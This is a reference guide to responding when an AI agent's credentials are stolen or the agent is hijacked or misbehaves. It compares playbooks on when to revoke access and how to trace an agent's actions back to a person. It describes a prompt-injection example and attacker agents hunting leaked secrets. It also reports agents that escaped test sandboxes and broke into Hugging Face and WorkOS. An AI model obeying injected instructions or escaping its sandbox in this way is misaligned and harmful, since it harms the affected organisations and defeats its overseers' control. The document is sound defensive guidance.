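# AI agent compromise: what to decide before revoking credentials

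## AI agents, their credentials and the normal course of incident response

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on other systems, for example by searching a mailbox, querying a database, editing a file or placing an order. To do this, the agent needs credentials, which are anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, a certificate, a token or an API key (a secret string that a program sends with each request). When an outsider steals those credentials or hijacks the agent, or the agent starts doing things that nobody asked for, the obvious response is to revoke the credentials, which means making them invalid at the service that issued them. Revoking them is very often right, but it also stops any work that runs on them and can make the incident harder to reconstruct. Responders therefore have to decide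 whether to cut access at once or settle a few questions first.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order gives SI the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI. An "SI agent" in a federal guideline is therefore an ordinary AI agent, although "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Agencies need not rewrite older documents, and some were still writing "AI" in December, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

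### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the host or the runtime, turns that text into actions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. The host shows the model a list of tools, the model emits a structured call to one of them, and the host executes the call. The result goes back to the model and may shape its next step.

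Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The host passes the request to the model along with descriptions of two tools, one for the accounting system and one for email. The model emits a call to the accounting tool requesting all invoices more than thirty days overdue. The host attaches a credential and forwards the call to the accounting service, which checks the credential and returns forty names. The host passes these to the model, the model emits forty calls to the email tool, and the host sends the emails using a second credential. Neither credential needs to appear in the model's context. Each service receives only well-formed calls with a valid credential attached, not the bookkeeper's original request.

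So four parties that older software kept close together can be separate: the user who wanted something done, the model that picked the action, the host that holds the credentials, and the service that carries the action out. Surapani and colleagues connect this to what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary acts with authority that the person behind the request may not have for that operation. On their account, a valid credential establishes very little, so one also has to ask whose authority the agent is using, for what task, and through which chain of delegation.

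That chain can be longer than in the bookkeeper's case. An agent may hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which may have credentials of their own. Many agents also reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all from the sixteen months to February 2026. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, notes that MCP's first design had no authentication. It also describes a gap that was still open when the paper was written. After the agent logs in to an MCP server, the server must log in to the final service, such as Salesforce or GitHub, and developers often write their own method for that second step. One tool call can thus use two credentials, and the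 one that reaches the customer records may be on a server that the agent's owner has never inspected.

### The credentials an agent may hold

Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), writes that an AI system can hold execution roles, API keys, service accounts, trust chains between services, and delegation tokens. Specialists call these non-human identities because software uses them rather than people. Saul wants organisations to catalogue them before an incident. Sorting them into four types helps anyone who may have to revoke them.

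A static API key is the most basic kind of credential. A service issues a secret string, someone pastes it into the agent's settings, and anyone who has the string can generally use it from anywhere. A service account is an account in the organisation's own directory or cloud that a program uses to log in. It has a name, a set of permissions and usually a password or key, and several programs may share it.

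A platform identity replaces the stored secret. The cloud or container system that runs the agent issues proof of what the agent is, and the agent exchanges that proof for tokens at other services. *Workload Identity* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes an industry shift toward this approach. Finally, a delegated token carries a person's authority. For instance, a user logs in and agrees to let the agent read a calendar, and the service gives the agent a short-lived pass called an access token. The service often adds a longer-lived refresh token, which the agent can trade for new access tokens.

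| Credential | How long it typically lives | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Until somebody deletes it, unless the issuer sets an expiry date | The account holder, at the service that issued it |
| Service account | The account indefinitely; its password or key until somebody changes it | The administrator of the directory or cloud account |
| Platform identity | Tokens for minutes or hours, with automatic renewal while the agent runs | The platform's administrator, by removing the identity or its permissions |
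| Delegated token | Access token for minutes or hours; refresh token for much longer | The user, by withdrawing consent; often an administrator as well |

These are general ranges. IDPro, a professional association for identity specialists, likewise distinguishes only between tokens that expire within minutes or hours and tokens that stay valid for extended periods, and whoever sets up the service chooses between them. Short lifetimes also protect less than they seem to. South notes that a long-running task may outlive its first access token, so an agent that runs overnight probably holds a longer-lived credential or can keep requesting new tokens.

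The right-hand column of the table doesn't show how the work is divided between provider and customer. In cloud services, the provider issues and signs the tokens while the customer looks after the secrets inside its own applications, as Galluzzo and Regenscheid explain in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (2025), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA have since finalised it, and Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) lists revoking access among the tasks that provider and customer have to coordinate. Even then, revocation may not fully cut off access, since a service that validates tokens without checking with a central authority can go on accepting one after its issuer has cancelled it.

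Delegated tokens can also make it hard to tell an agent's actions from its user's. South distinguishes true delegation, in which the agent proves that it acts on behalf of a named user while remaining identifiable as itself, from impersonation, in which the agent acts as the user. He reports that agents currently often impersonate users. If an agent sends forty emails while impersonating a bookkeeper, the log shows the bookkeeper's name on them and no sign that software sent them.

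### Three incidents that look alike in a log

An identity log records which credential called which service, when, and what it requested. That is enough to show that something is wrong, but usually not what kind of problem it is. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, in which one of the company's experts argues that a hijacked or misled agent looks, in such a log, like a compromised service account working faster. BeyondTrust sells identity tools and has a reason to put identity first, but the claim follows from how tool calls work, since the service receives the credential and the request but not the reason for it. The company's own research also supports the point about speed. In it, coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to some 132,000 requests,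 or nearly ten commands per request.

An outsider may have stolen the credential without the agent being involved. In October 2026 OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had leaked. It said 1.4% of users were affected. Some users reported unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to $1,700 in a single night. OpenCode had stored the keys but could not cancel them. According to Lebanon24, only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, at the request of the account holder, who may not yet know about the leak.

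Alternatively, the agent may still hold its credential but be using it on an attacker's instructions. In this attack, called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain a line telling the assistant to forward last month's contracts to an outside address. If the model treats that line as an instruction, it issues a forwarding call and the host runs it with the user's token. Surapani and colleagues describe the attack as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority, and use the inbox as their example of a tool that is both something to protect and a source of hostile text. Replacing the token does not fix the problem, because the token was not stolen and the message is still in the mailbox when the agent restarts.

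An AI agent may also take unauthorised actions without an attacker. In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models, which were supposed to be cut off from the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Four leading laboratories disclosed about thirty cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security vendor. He thinks the true number is above eighty and estimates that about half the incidents reached an outside party. All of the cases come from laboratories testing their own systems, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary company's agent oversteps, but they show that it can happen without an intruder. Of the three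 situations, this is the only one that new federal guidance counts as a "control incident", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

The expert whom Lebanon24 summarises doubts that responders can apply such a distinction in the first hour, because they generally don't yet know the agent's purpose and have only an identity, its permissions and a list of actions. That seems right about the log, but other records help. If the agent's host kept a history of its tool calls, a call that appears at the service but not in that history suggests that an outsider is using a stolen key. Finding and comparing the two records takes time, though, and the credential stays live in the meantime.

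### The conventional lifecycle

Ordinary incidents have a well-established response routine, and the usual American reference for it is NIST's Special Publication 800-61. NIST's guidance on incident response goes back to 1991, according to the timeline in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). The current text, revision 3, was published in April 2025 as *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025).

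The previous revision, from 2012, drew incident response as a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which fed back into preparation. Revision 3 replaces the circle with the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the groundwork an organisation does all the time, and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons flow back from every stage as people learn them. Nelson and colleagues explain that they made the change because most incidents in 2012 were narrow and over within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. They also left detailed instructions to playbooks, which are written sequences of steps for one kind of incident, because such instructions go out of date too fast for a fixed document.

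Practitioners still use the older phases. In the abstract of a talk at a May 2026 workshop, published by NIST (2026), Saul kept them but argued that each phase "requires rethinking" when the target is a model or an autonomous agent. The most important terms are containment, eradication and recovery, which together make up the middle phase. Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing an incident from expanding. Eradication removes the intruder's ways of getting in and staying in, for instance by deleting malware and fixing the vulnerabilities the intruder used. In recovery, staff restore systems to normal operation and confirm that they work.

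For an infected laptop, containment means moving the machine to an isolated network where it can reach nothing of value. Eradication means deleting the malware and closing the hole it came through. Recovery means rebuilding the machine or restoring it from a clean backup, checking it for traces of the intruder, and returning it to its user. For a stolen user account, responders block sign-in and end any open sessions. They then look for what the intruder left behind, such as a rule that forwards mail or an extra device enrolled for login, before setting a new password and letting the user back in. Nelson and colleagues list disabling breached accounts under eradication, though most people would do it within minutes. The boundary between containment and eradication is loose in practice, and it matters little when the account belongs to one person.

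Revision 3 allows responders to wait. It tells them to balance a quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly, and it mentions steering an intruder into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, to watch them. It warns that an intentional delay can be dangerous because the intruder may gain further access, and it advises talking to the legal department first.

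### What changes when the account belongs to an agent

The normal incident response routine works for laptops and people partly because responders can take a few things for granted. A quarantined laptop keeps its evidence on its own disk, and its owner can borrow another one. A person whose account was stolen can tell the help desk which of yesterday's logins were theirs.

The usual incident response routine is harder to apply to an AI agent. An agent may work through a dozen services at once, so isolating one machine may not stop it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May workshop raised this difficulty. Responders can ask the agent what it did, but a vendor's co-founder advises in TechRadar that they treat its answer as a claim, not evidence. The answer is especially unreliable if the agent is still following an attacker's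 instructions. NIST plans to adapt SP 800-61 to AI. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and possibly another for misuse and malfunction. For now, responders have to adapt the existing routine themselves.

Responders have to deal with the agent's credential almost immediately. An attacker who has stolen the key, or planted instructions for the agent, can do harm through the credential for as long as it stays valid. The business also depends on it. For example, invoices may go out under it, and so may the payroll export if someone reused the service account. Much of the evidence is tied to it too, because the services the agent reached record activity under the credential's identifier, in logs the agent did not write. While the credential still works, responders can also watch where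 it is used next. Revoking it shuts the attacker out, stops the work and ends this monitoring at the same time.

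## Whether to revoke at once or ask questions first

Because revocation has all of these effects together, a responder has to choose when to do it, and published playbooks differ on the timing. Some put revocation first. Others put it after the team has determined the incident's scope, and one makes immediate revocation the default but allows a short delay if the person in charge approves.

### The published orders

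In *SoK*, a survey of the ways attackers can reach AI agents, Dehghantanha (2026) says a team that suspects a compromise should first isolate the agent. This means revoking its credentials, blocking its egress (the data and requests that leave the organisation's systems), freezing its queues of waiting tasks and taking a snapshot of its sandboxes. The team should then preserve logs, conversation history and memory. A runbook in another appendix puts blocking egress before revoking credentials. Dehghantanha doesn't comment on the difference and may not have intended either list as a strict sequence, but a team that copies one into a script will run the steps in the order listed.

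A Microsoft post on incident response for AI lists "Containment before investigation" among the principles that carry over from ordinary incidents. Teams should stop the harm first and investigate in parallel. Microsoft's examples of containment are disabling a feature, applying a content filter and throttling access while the team determines the scope. The post is mostly about models that produce harmful text, where there may be no credential to revoke. It supports stopping the harm before explaining it, but doesn't establish that this requires revoking a credential.

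CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) comes closest to having responders assess the scope of a compromise before they revoke credentials. CoSAI is the Coalition for Secure AI, an open project of the standards body OASIS. In the framework's general workflow, responders confirm the incident, estimate its scope, identify the affected users and data, collect evidence, and make forensic copies, all before containment. A quick-start table lists revoking leaked keys under containment, while the executive summary lists rotating keys and tokens (issuing new ones and retiring the old) under eradication and recovery. A team could reconcile the two by revoking the leaked key early and replacing related keys later, though CoSAI doesn't say this.

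*The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook* (Nakash, 2026) lists eight steps for the first fifteen minutes and puts revocation sixth. Nakash co-founded Reco, which sells software for keeping track of agents. His default is to cut access immediately if the agent is exposing sensitive data, sharing externally, making privileged writes or still spreading its actions. A team may save grant details and logs first only if doing so does not materially increase the risk. A longer delay is allowed only when the team cannot preserve the evidence another way, and the incident commander, who leads the response, must explicitly approve it, set a time limit and document the choice.

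| Playbook | Order of steps | Place of revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Dehghantanha, incident checklist | Revoke credentials; block egress; freeze queues; snapshot sandboxes; preserve logs and memory | First |
| Dehghantanha, runbook | Classify severity; isolate the agent; block egress; revoke or rotate credentials; snapshot state; notify | After isolation and the egress block |
| Microsoft | Disable, filter or throttle, with investigation in parallel; widen the measures over 24 hours; fix the source | No fixed place |
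| CoSAI, general workflow | Confirm; estimate scope; collect evidence; contain; eradicate; recover | After scoping |
| Nakash | Record time, owner and agent; identify the credential; export permissions and activity; save logs; check for live harm; revoke; record the time; look for other installations | Sixth of eight, or at once if harm is live |

These sequences conflict less than they appear to in the right-hand column. The five steps that Nakash puts before revocation consist of looking things up and saving copies, and his target for completing all eight steps is 15 minutes. The main difference is between his procedure and CoSAI's general workflow, which sets no time limit on scoping, so a team could follow it exactly and still leave an intruder with a working credential at the end of the day.

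CoSAI also supplies six sample playbooks modelled on CACAO, a format that lets software run a playbook step by step. The order of their steps is therefore more literal than the order of actions in a survey sentence.

| Sample playbook | First move after detection | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | None; an analyst checks the anomaly | None |
| Prompt injection | Find the route of the injection, then quarantine the user's session, filter the retrieved document or take the agent offline | Alert the security team; log |
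| Memory injection | Quarantine the agent's session and the poisoned memory | Alert; analyse; clean the memory; log |
| Poisoned search tags | Remove the item from the search index | Alert; review tags; rebuild the index; log |
| Theft of cloud credentials through a tricked server | Quarantine the machine and revoke its credentials | Alert; audit permissions; audit what left; notify regulators and customers; log |
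| Poisoned agent memory or knowledge base | Isolate the suspect records | Alert; review; clean; log |

Of the six playbooks, only the cloud one has responders disable keys, and they do it before auditing permissions or finding out what data was taken. It is also the only one in which the attacker holds a credential. Its case study is the 2019 Capital One breach, in which the attacker used temporary credentials to reach more than 700 storage buckets and took personal data on over 106 million people. In the other playbooks the attacker controls a document, a memory record or a prompt, so responders quarantine that item and leave the credentials alone.

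That pattern is sensible, but it lacks a step for injections that arrive through web content. In those cases, responders following the sample playbook filter the retrieved document and alert the security team, but they don't stop the agent, which may already have acted on the text.

### The case for speed

The strongest reason to revoke first is how quickly an intruder can use a stolen credential. On 5 November 2026, Microsoft disclosed in *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* that attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in. ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses). An operator states a goal in plain language, and AI agents plan and run the steps.

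Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an intrusion in which an agent found an application's leaked secret in public GitHub code and used it to sign in to Microsoft Entra ID, an identity service, under the application's own account. Five minutes after the search began, the agent started pulling data from Azure Key Vault, where the victim kept other secrets. A batch of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent was making the same requests with the right version, without help from a person. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributes the five-minute case to agentic software in general and not to ARTEX by name, though this doesn't change the timing.

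The agent in this case belonged to the intruder, so the case is evidence about stolen credentials, not about a company's own agent going wrong. It also doesn't show that a team could have revoked access before the first secrets were taken. The timing is measured from a GitHub search that the victim couldn't see, and the sign-in to Entra ID was probably the first event in the victim's own logs. By the time a person had read an alert, those secrets would have been gone. Revoking still matters then because a key vault holds more credentials, and each of them may open another system. In an intrusion like this one, ten minutes spent finding the application's owner could allow far more damage than the first five minutes did.

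Other cases leave more time to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* describes an intruder who queried an internet provider's subscriber records seven minutes after the first detected activity. Within thirteen minutes the intruder had planted remote-control scripts on three neighbouring servers. Cutting access at minute ten would have been too late to protect the records but might have protected the servers. Microsoft investigated and found that an AI framework had assisted parts of the operation, but could not establish that it ran all of it.

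At the slower end, Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a group that tried passwords against Microsoft 365 accounts, failing more than 151,000 times, and gained privileged access in less than three hours. Security companies publish the cases that stand out, so these times are probably faster than usual, but five minutes to three hours is still much shorter than the days or weeks that incident responders used to plan for.

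Speed also matters because a leaked credential stays useful until someone revokes it. In a test by GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository and pointed an ARTEX build at it. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of them, and it began looking within 6 to 13 seconds even when the prompt did not mention credentials. It recovered one key from the repository's history after a developer had deleted it in the next change, which shows that deleting a credential from a file is no substitute for revoking it. The model declined to use what it found, so the test covers discovery only, as Help Net Security notes.

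According to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, someone stole secrets from Microsoft's automated build system in May 2026 and used them to publish malicious packages. Others quickly removed the packages, but Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets. About a month later, the same attacker seems to have used them again to plant malware in 73 Microsoft repositories.

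The case for revoking at once is weaker when the credential has not left the agent. Suppose an email has hijacked an assistant, or a coding agent has begun deleting files nobody asked it to touch. Either agent can do damage fast, so someone has to stop it quickly, but switching off its host is as quick as cancelling its token and halts the same calls.

### The case for delay

The most obvious risk of revoking at once is an outage. In the case of Microsoft's stolen secrets, GitHub disabled the 73 repositories, and every automated workflow that referred to one popular component, Azure/functions-action@v1, stopped working, including many that belonged to other organisations. GitHub was taking code offline rather than cancelling a key, but revoking a shared credential can cause the same kind of outage, because its owner often has no list of the systems that rely on it.

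The AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) is a framework that extends ordinary incident response to AI. In its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that organisations often cannot observe why an AI system acted or control only the part that is misbehaving. They may then fail to grasp the scope of the incident and suspend whole systems when suspending a part would have been enough. The institute also warns that fixed countermeasures can cause excessive downtime when the system changes as it runs.

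The institute sorts systems by whether operators can observe them and whether they can control them. It expects operators who can control a system but not observe it to overreact. The framework is conceptual and has no data on how often organisations overreact, but the reasoning is sound. It supports building better records and more selective shutdown controls beforehand more than it supports waiting during an incident. A team that has neither may be right to shut down more than it needs to.

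The risk of an outage is a stronger reason to delay revocation when an agent is acting outside its task than in the other situations. No outsider has the credential, so pausing the agent stops the harm, and the credential can stay active for the payroll export that shares it. The same is true of a hijacked agent, provided the attacker's instructions did not get it to reveal its credentials. If an outsider has stolen the credential, sharing it across systems makes revocation more disruptive but also gives the thief access to more.

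Revoking credentials puts only some of the evidence at risk. Cancelling a token does not erase the logs at the services where someone used it, but the team can lose the agent's live state, including its conversation, working memory and sandbox files. Some hosts delete these when a session ends or its calls begin to fail. CoSAI points out that a model generally won't give the same output twice, even for the same input, so investigators cannot replay the incident later to recover what they didn't save. The list of permissions the agent held can also vanish from an administrator's screen once the grant is gone, and Nakash wants teams to export it before changing any further settings.

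The argument for asking questions first applies mainly to hijacked agents and agents acting outside their task, because their sessions contain the explanation for what they did. If an attacker is using the credential from their own machine, the agent's session has little useful evidence. Even when the evidence matters, saving it may take two minutes, and a team can often pause the agent first so that it can't act while they copy the session.

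The last worry comes from conventional intrusions. A patient human intruder often has several ways in, such as a second account or a hidden remote-access tool. If responders close one, the intruder learns that someone is watching and may switch to the others or go quiet. Experienced teams therefore sometimes find every way in first and then close them all together.

Delaying revocation to avoid alerting an attacker only makes sense when an outsider has a credential and perhaps other access as well. If the agent overstepped without an attacker involved, there is nobody to alert. Someone who planted a hostile email may notice that the agent has stopped following the instructions in it, but often has no access beyond the email.

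Automated attack tools have weakened the argument for waiting, even when a credential has been stolen. ARTEX makes no attempt to hide by default, according to Help Net Security, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that such frameworks generally give up stealth for speed. A tool that retries a failed request in 28 seconds will detect a dead credential almost immediately and try the next one. It will also keep collecting credentials while the team maps footholds. A person may still be directing the tool. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that a human operator steered the agents at key decision points in one campaign against more than 200 organisations. The sensible compromise is probably to spend a few minutes finding the credentials the thief could have reached, then revoke them together.

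### The 2012 criteria

NIST had a more general method for weighing these costs. Revision 2 of SP 800-61, from 2012, advised organisations to write a separate containment strategy for each major type of incident. It listed six criteria for choosing one, and they translate well to an agent's credential:

- **Potential damage and theft.** What could the holder of this credential still take or break?
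- **Need to preserve evidence.** Will cutting access destroy anything that the team cannot copy first?
- **Service availability.** Which internal and external services stop when the credential does?
- **Time and resources needed.** Can someone on duty revoke it now, or does only a supplier have that power?
- **Effectiveness.** Does the measure contain the incident fully or only partly?
- **Duration.** Is this an emergency workaround to remove within hours, a temporary one for a couple of weeks, or a permanent solution?

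NIST gave the criteria no weights, so they serve only as a checklist. The last two are easy to overlook when a team is debating whether to revoke now or later. They suggest that the team can use a partial measure for an hour while it prepares a complete one.

The 2012 text advised organisations that delay containment to monitor an attacker to do so only in a sandbox, after discussing it with their legal department. An organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the attacker uses the compromised system against someone else. The text also warned, as revision 3 still does, that delay can give the attacker further access.

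NIST also cautioned in 2012 that containment can cause damage. Its example was a malicious program that regularly checks whether it can reach another machine and destroys the disk's contents when it can't. Cutting off an AI agent can cause milder damage even if the agent isn't malicious. If its credential is revoked while it is moving records from one database to another, some records may exist in both and others in neither. This is a reason to record what the agent was doing when its access was cut, but it seldom justifies letting the agent finish.

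### Holds

A hold is a reversible restriction that leaves the credential in place. It is the practical middle course because a team can apply one within a minute or so and lift it if the alarm is false. Dehghantanha describes four: pausing the tools that change things, running the agent in a simulation mode where its actions have no effect, requiring a person to approve each action, and restricting outbound traffic, all while preserving the session for investigators. These four cover most situations, and CoSAI also lists disabling tools among its containment measures for agents.

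| Hold | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Further tool calls from that agent's host | A thief using the credential from elsewhere; sub-agents that run separately; jobs that a service has already accepted |
| Block egress | Data leaving through the agent's own network connection | Changes to internal systems; data leaving through a permitted service such as email; a thief outside the network |
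| Make tools read-only | Sending, editing, deleting and paying | Reading everything within the agent's permissions; a thief, if the limit is in the host and not at the service |
| Suspend the identity | New logins by that account from anywhere | Tokens that some services accept until they expire; separate credentials that the agent holds for other services |

Where a hold takes effect matters more than how strict it is. Pausing the agent, or making its tools read-only in the host's settings, restricts the agent but doesn't stop someone who has a copy of its key. Suspending the identity stops both, because it takes effect at the service that checks the credential. It also blocks everything else that logs in under the same account, so it is nearly as disruptive as revocation, but an administrator can undo it without issuing new secrets. Nakash calls suspending the account the blunt option and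 thinks people often choose it first by mistake.

Blocking egress is the weakest of the four against a capable intruder. When direct outbound connections failed at the internet provider, the intruder set up an internal relay. The data left through webhooks and notification services, which many companies allow, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A hijacked agent that can still send email can also put the data in a message, without needing an open network connection.

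Teams should probably use simulation mode more than they do. The hijacked agent keeps making tool calls, but the host records them instead of executing them. The team can then see what the attacker's instructions were steering the agent towards without affecting any services. This is close to the sandbox that NIST accepted in 2012. Simulation mode only works if the host controls every tool, including any that connect through someone else's server.

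Dehghantanha advises operators who require human approval to staff the approval queue so that decisions come in time. An agent that issues ten commands for each request will fill the queue quickly, and a tired reviewer who approves everything doesn't stop any of them.

Only whoever runs an agent can put it on hold. In the autumn of 2026, a security researcher's agent, which was running ARTEX for a benchmark, escaped its isolated test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a platform for software developers. For the researcher, this was an agent acting outside its task, and a pause would have stopped it. WorkOS could not pause the agent, so the intrusion called for the same response as one by a hostile outsider. According to Help Net Security, the company acknowledged that it had been slow to detect the unauthorised requests. It later blocked internet access to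 its internally developed tools and rotated the credentials of connected services. A team that relies only on a sandbox to contain an agent should bear in mind that the researcher's sandbox failed.

### How long a team can afford to wait

None of these playbooks quantifies the choice. The calculation below, which is original to this reference, compares the expected cost of revoking now with that of applying a hold and revoking *t* minutes later.

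If the team revokes now, it pays for the outage, *C*, and loses some evidence, which is worth *V*. If it waits *t* minutes, it keeps the evidence and pays a smaller outage cost, *C′*, because a replacement is ready by then. But the intruder or the faulty agent can go on doing harm that the hold doesn't stop. Call that harm *h* per minute and the probability that there really is a compromise *p*. The expected harm during the delay is then *p* × *h* × *t*. Waiting is cheaper only if *p* × *h* × *t* + *C′* is less than *C* + *V*, which rearranges to:

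*p* × *h* × *t* < (*C* − *C′*) + *V*

If the work can wait until tomorrow and the team can copy the evidence after revoking, the right-hand side is zero and no delay is justified. If the team spends the delay looking for someone to make the decision, and nobody prepares a replacement, then *C′* equals *C* and only the evidence can justify waiting. Dividing the right-hand side by *p* × *h* gives the longest justified delay, which an incident commander can use as the time limit.

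A good hold reduces *h* on the left-hand side, which gives the team more time. But if the hold pauses the agent, it stops the agent's work just as revocation would, and a careful team would add that loss to the left-hand side. The pause is then worthwhile mainly when other systems share the credential or when the alarm may be false. Evidence is also worth less when a compromise is unlikely, so a team that enters a low *p* on one side should not enter a high *V* on the other.

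The rule fails when the harm is irreversible. It assumes that harm builds up steadily and that money can make up for it, and neither is true of a copied customer database. An agent may do nothing for twenty minutes and then export everything in one call, so the average harm per minute is a poor guide to the harm in the next minute. As Nakash points out, revocation cannot bring back a file that an agent has already shared, unsend a message or withdraw text from a model provider.

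An expected value also treats a one per cent chance of ruin as equivalent to a certain loss a hundredth as large. Losses might average out for a company that faced thousands of such incidents, but not for one that goes bankrupt in the first. If the stolen credential unlocks other credentials, *h* also grows during the delay. Before doing the arithmetic, the team should therefore check whether the hold leaves open any action that would do serious and permanent damage, and revoke if it does. The inequality is for the remaining cases, where the worst outcome is expensive but the organisation can put it right.

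### Five questions, in order

Before an incident, someone should have the authority to decide between watching and revoking, and Nakash wants that person to be available outside business hours. During an incident, the team immediately applies a hold, sets a time limit, and starts on the questions below. It revokes as soon as an answer calls for it, or if the limit passes without an answer. Some answers call for revocation because waiting is dangerous, and others because revoking would disrupt little.

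1. **Which identity acted?** If the service's log shows calls that the agent's host never sent, assume that someone else has the credential. No hold on the agent will stop them, so revoke.
2. **Who else depends on the credential?** If nobody does, or if the other users can manage without it for a few hours, revoke. The outage is then small, and there is little to gain from waiting.
3. **What has left the organisation, and is anything still leaving?** Revoke if data is still going out, if the agent or intruder can still make privileged changes, or if either has reached a store of further credentials. In the last case the team must treat those credentials as stolen too.
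4. **What will take over the agent's work?** If a replacement with its own credential is ready, or the work can wait, revoke. If neither is true, preparing a replacement is the best use of the delay.
5. **What has to change before the agent runs again?** A poisoned memory entry or an altered prompt will cause the same trouble after a restart. If a scheduler or a helpful colleague could lift the pause before anyone has checked the agent's configuration, revoke, so that the agent comes back without access.

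## Which identity acted and who else depends on its credential

With a hold in place, the team usually starts from one log entry showing improper use of a credential. The team has to find out whose credential it is, who gave the agent its task, and what else would stop working if the credential were revoked. The answers determine how much access the team can revoke and how soon.

### From the log entry back to a person

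A service's log normally records an identifier for the credential, such as a key ID or an account name, but not the secret itself. The team can search for that identifier at the service or directory that issued the credential to find the issuing record, which should show who asked for the credential, when, for which program and with what permissions. If the program is an agent, the team then looks for whatever started its task, which may be a user, a schedule or another agent. If another agent started it, the team repeats these steps for that agent until it reaches a person.

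Suppose a customer database logs a large export at 02:14 by an account called summary-3. The directory shows that an orchestrating agent, which splits work among sub-agents, created the account at 02:11. Logs on the orchestrator's host show that a nightly schedule started the orchestrator, and the scheduler shows that a sales manager set up the job in March to summarise new customer accounts. The team now knows that a person authorised a summary but nobody authorised an export of the whole database. Disabling summary-3 will achieve little, because the orchestrator can create another account.

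An undated guide to agent incidents from the trade publication SC Media makes this lookup the second of its eight stages. It warns that teams often act before confirming the delegation chain, and then restrict the wrong identity or miss the original authorisation. It recommends tracing each delegation in reverse, starting from the acting agent's credential. Working backwards is also faster, because each record points to one parent, while a search from the sales manager would branch into everything the manager had ever set up.

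The guide asks for four records. Few organisations will have all of them, so the last column of the table suggests substitutes.

| Record | What it shows | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Agent registry entry | What the agent may do, and its limits | A hand-kept list of agents, their identities, tools and owners |
| Credential issuance record | The agent's authority when the task began and when the incident happened | The current permissions at the issuing service, exported before anyone changes them |
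| Dispatching principal record | The user, schedule or agent that started the task | The host's job history or task queue |
| Delegation chain log | Each handover from one agent to the next | The tool-call histories of the hosts involved, matched by hand |

For organisations without a registry, SC Media suggests keeping a list by hand, limited to agents in high-consequence work. The issuance record is worth checking for the agent's permissions both when its task began and at the time of the incident. If they were wider at the time of the incident, someone or something widened them in between, and the team needs to know who or what did.

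SC Media also proposes picking any agent credential in active use and testing whether the organisation's systems can produce the complete chain, from the person to the acting agent, within two minutes. If they can't, reconstructing the chain will delay containment in a real incident. The guide includes no reason for the two-minute limit, but it roughly fits Nakash's runbook, described above, which leaves just under two minutes for each of its eight steps.

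The agent that everyone knows about will pass the test, so a team learns more by picking credentials at random, making sure to include one that a sub-agent uses and one that a supplier holds. It also learns more by running the test when the engineer who built the system is away. The team can score the test by attribution completeness, which *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain of responsibility. If a team samples twenty recent actions and traces twelve of them to a person, it scores 60%.

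Most organisations would probably struggle to trace an agent's actions. In an autumn 2025 survey of 285 respondents by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, 28% said their organisation could reliably trace agent actions to a human or system across all its environments. Only 21% said it kept a real-time registry of its agents. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey. Surapani and colleagues cite the 28% as the share that can trace actions to a human sponsor, but the figure also includes tracing to a system, so the share that can trace actions to a person may be lower.

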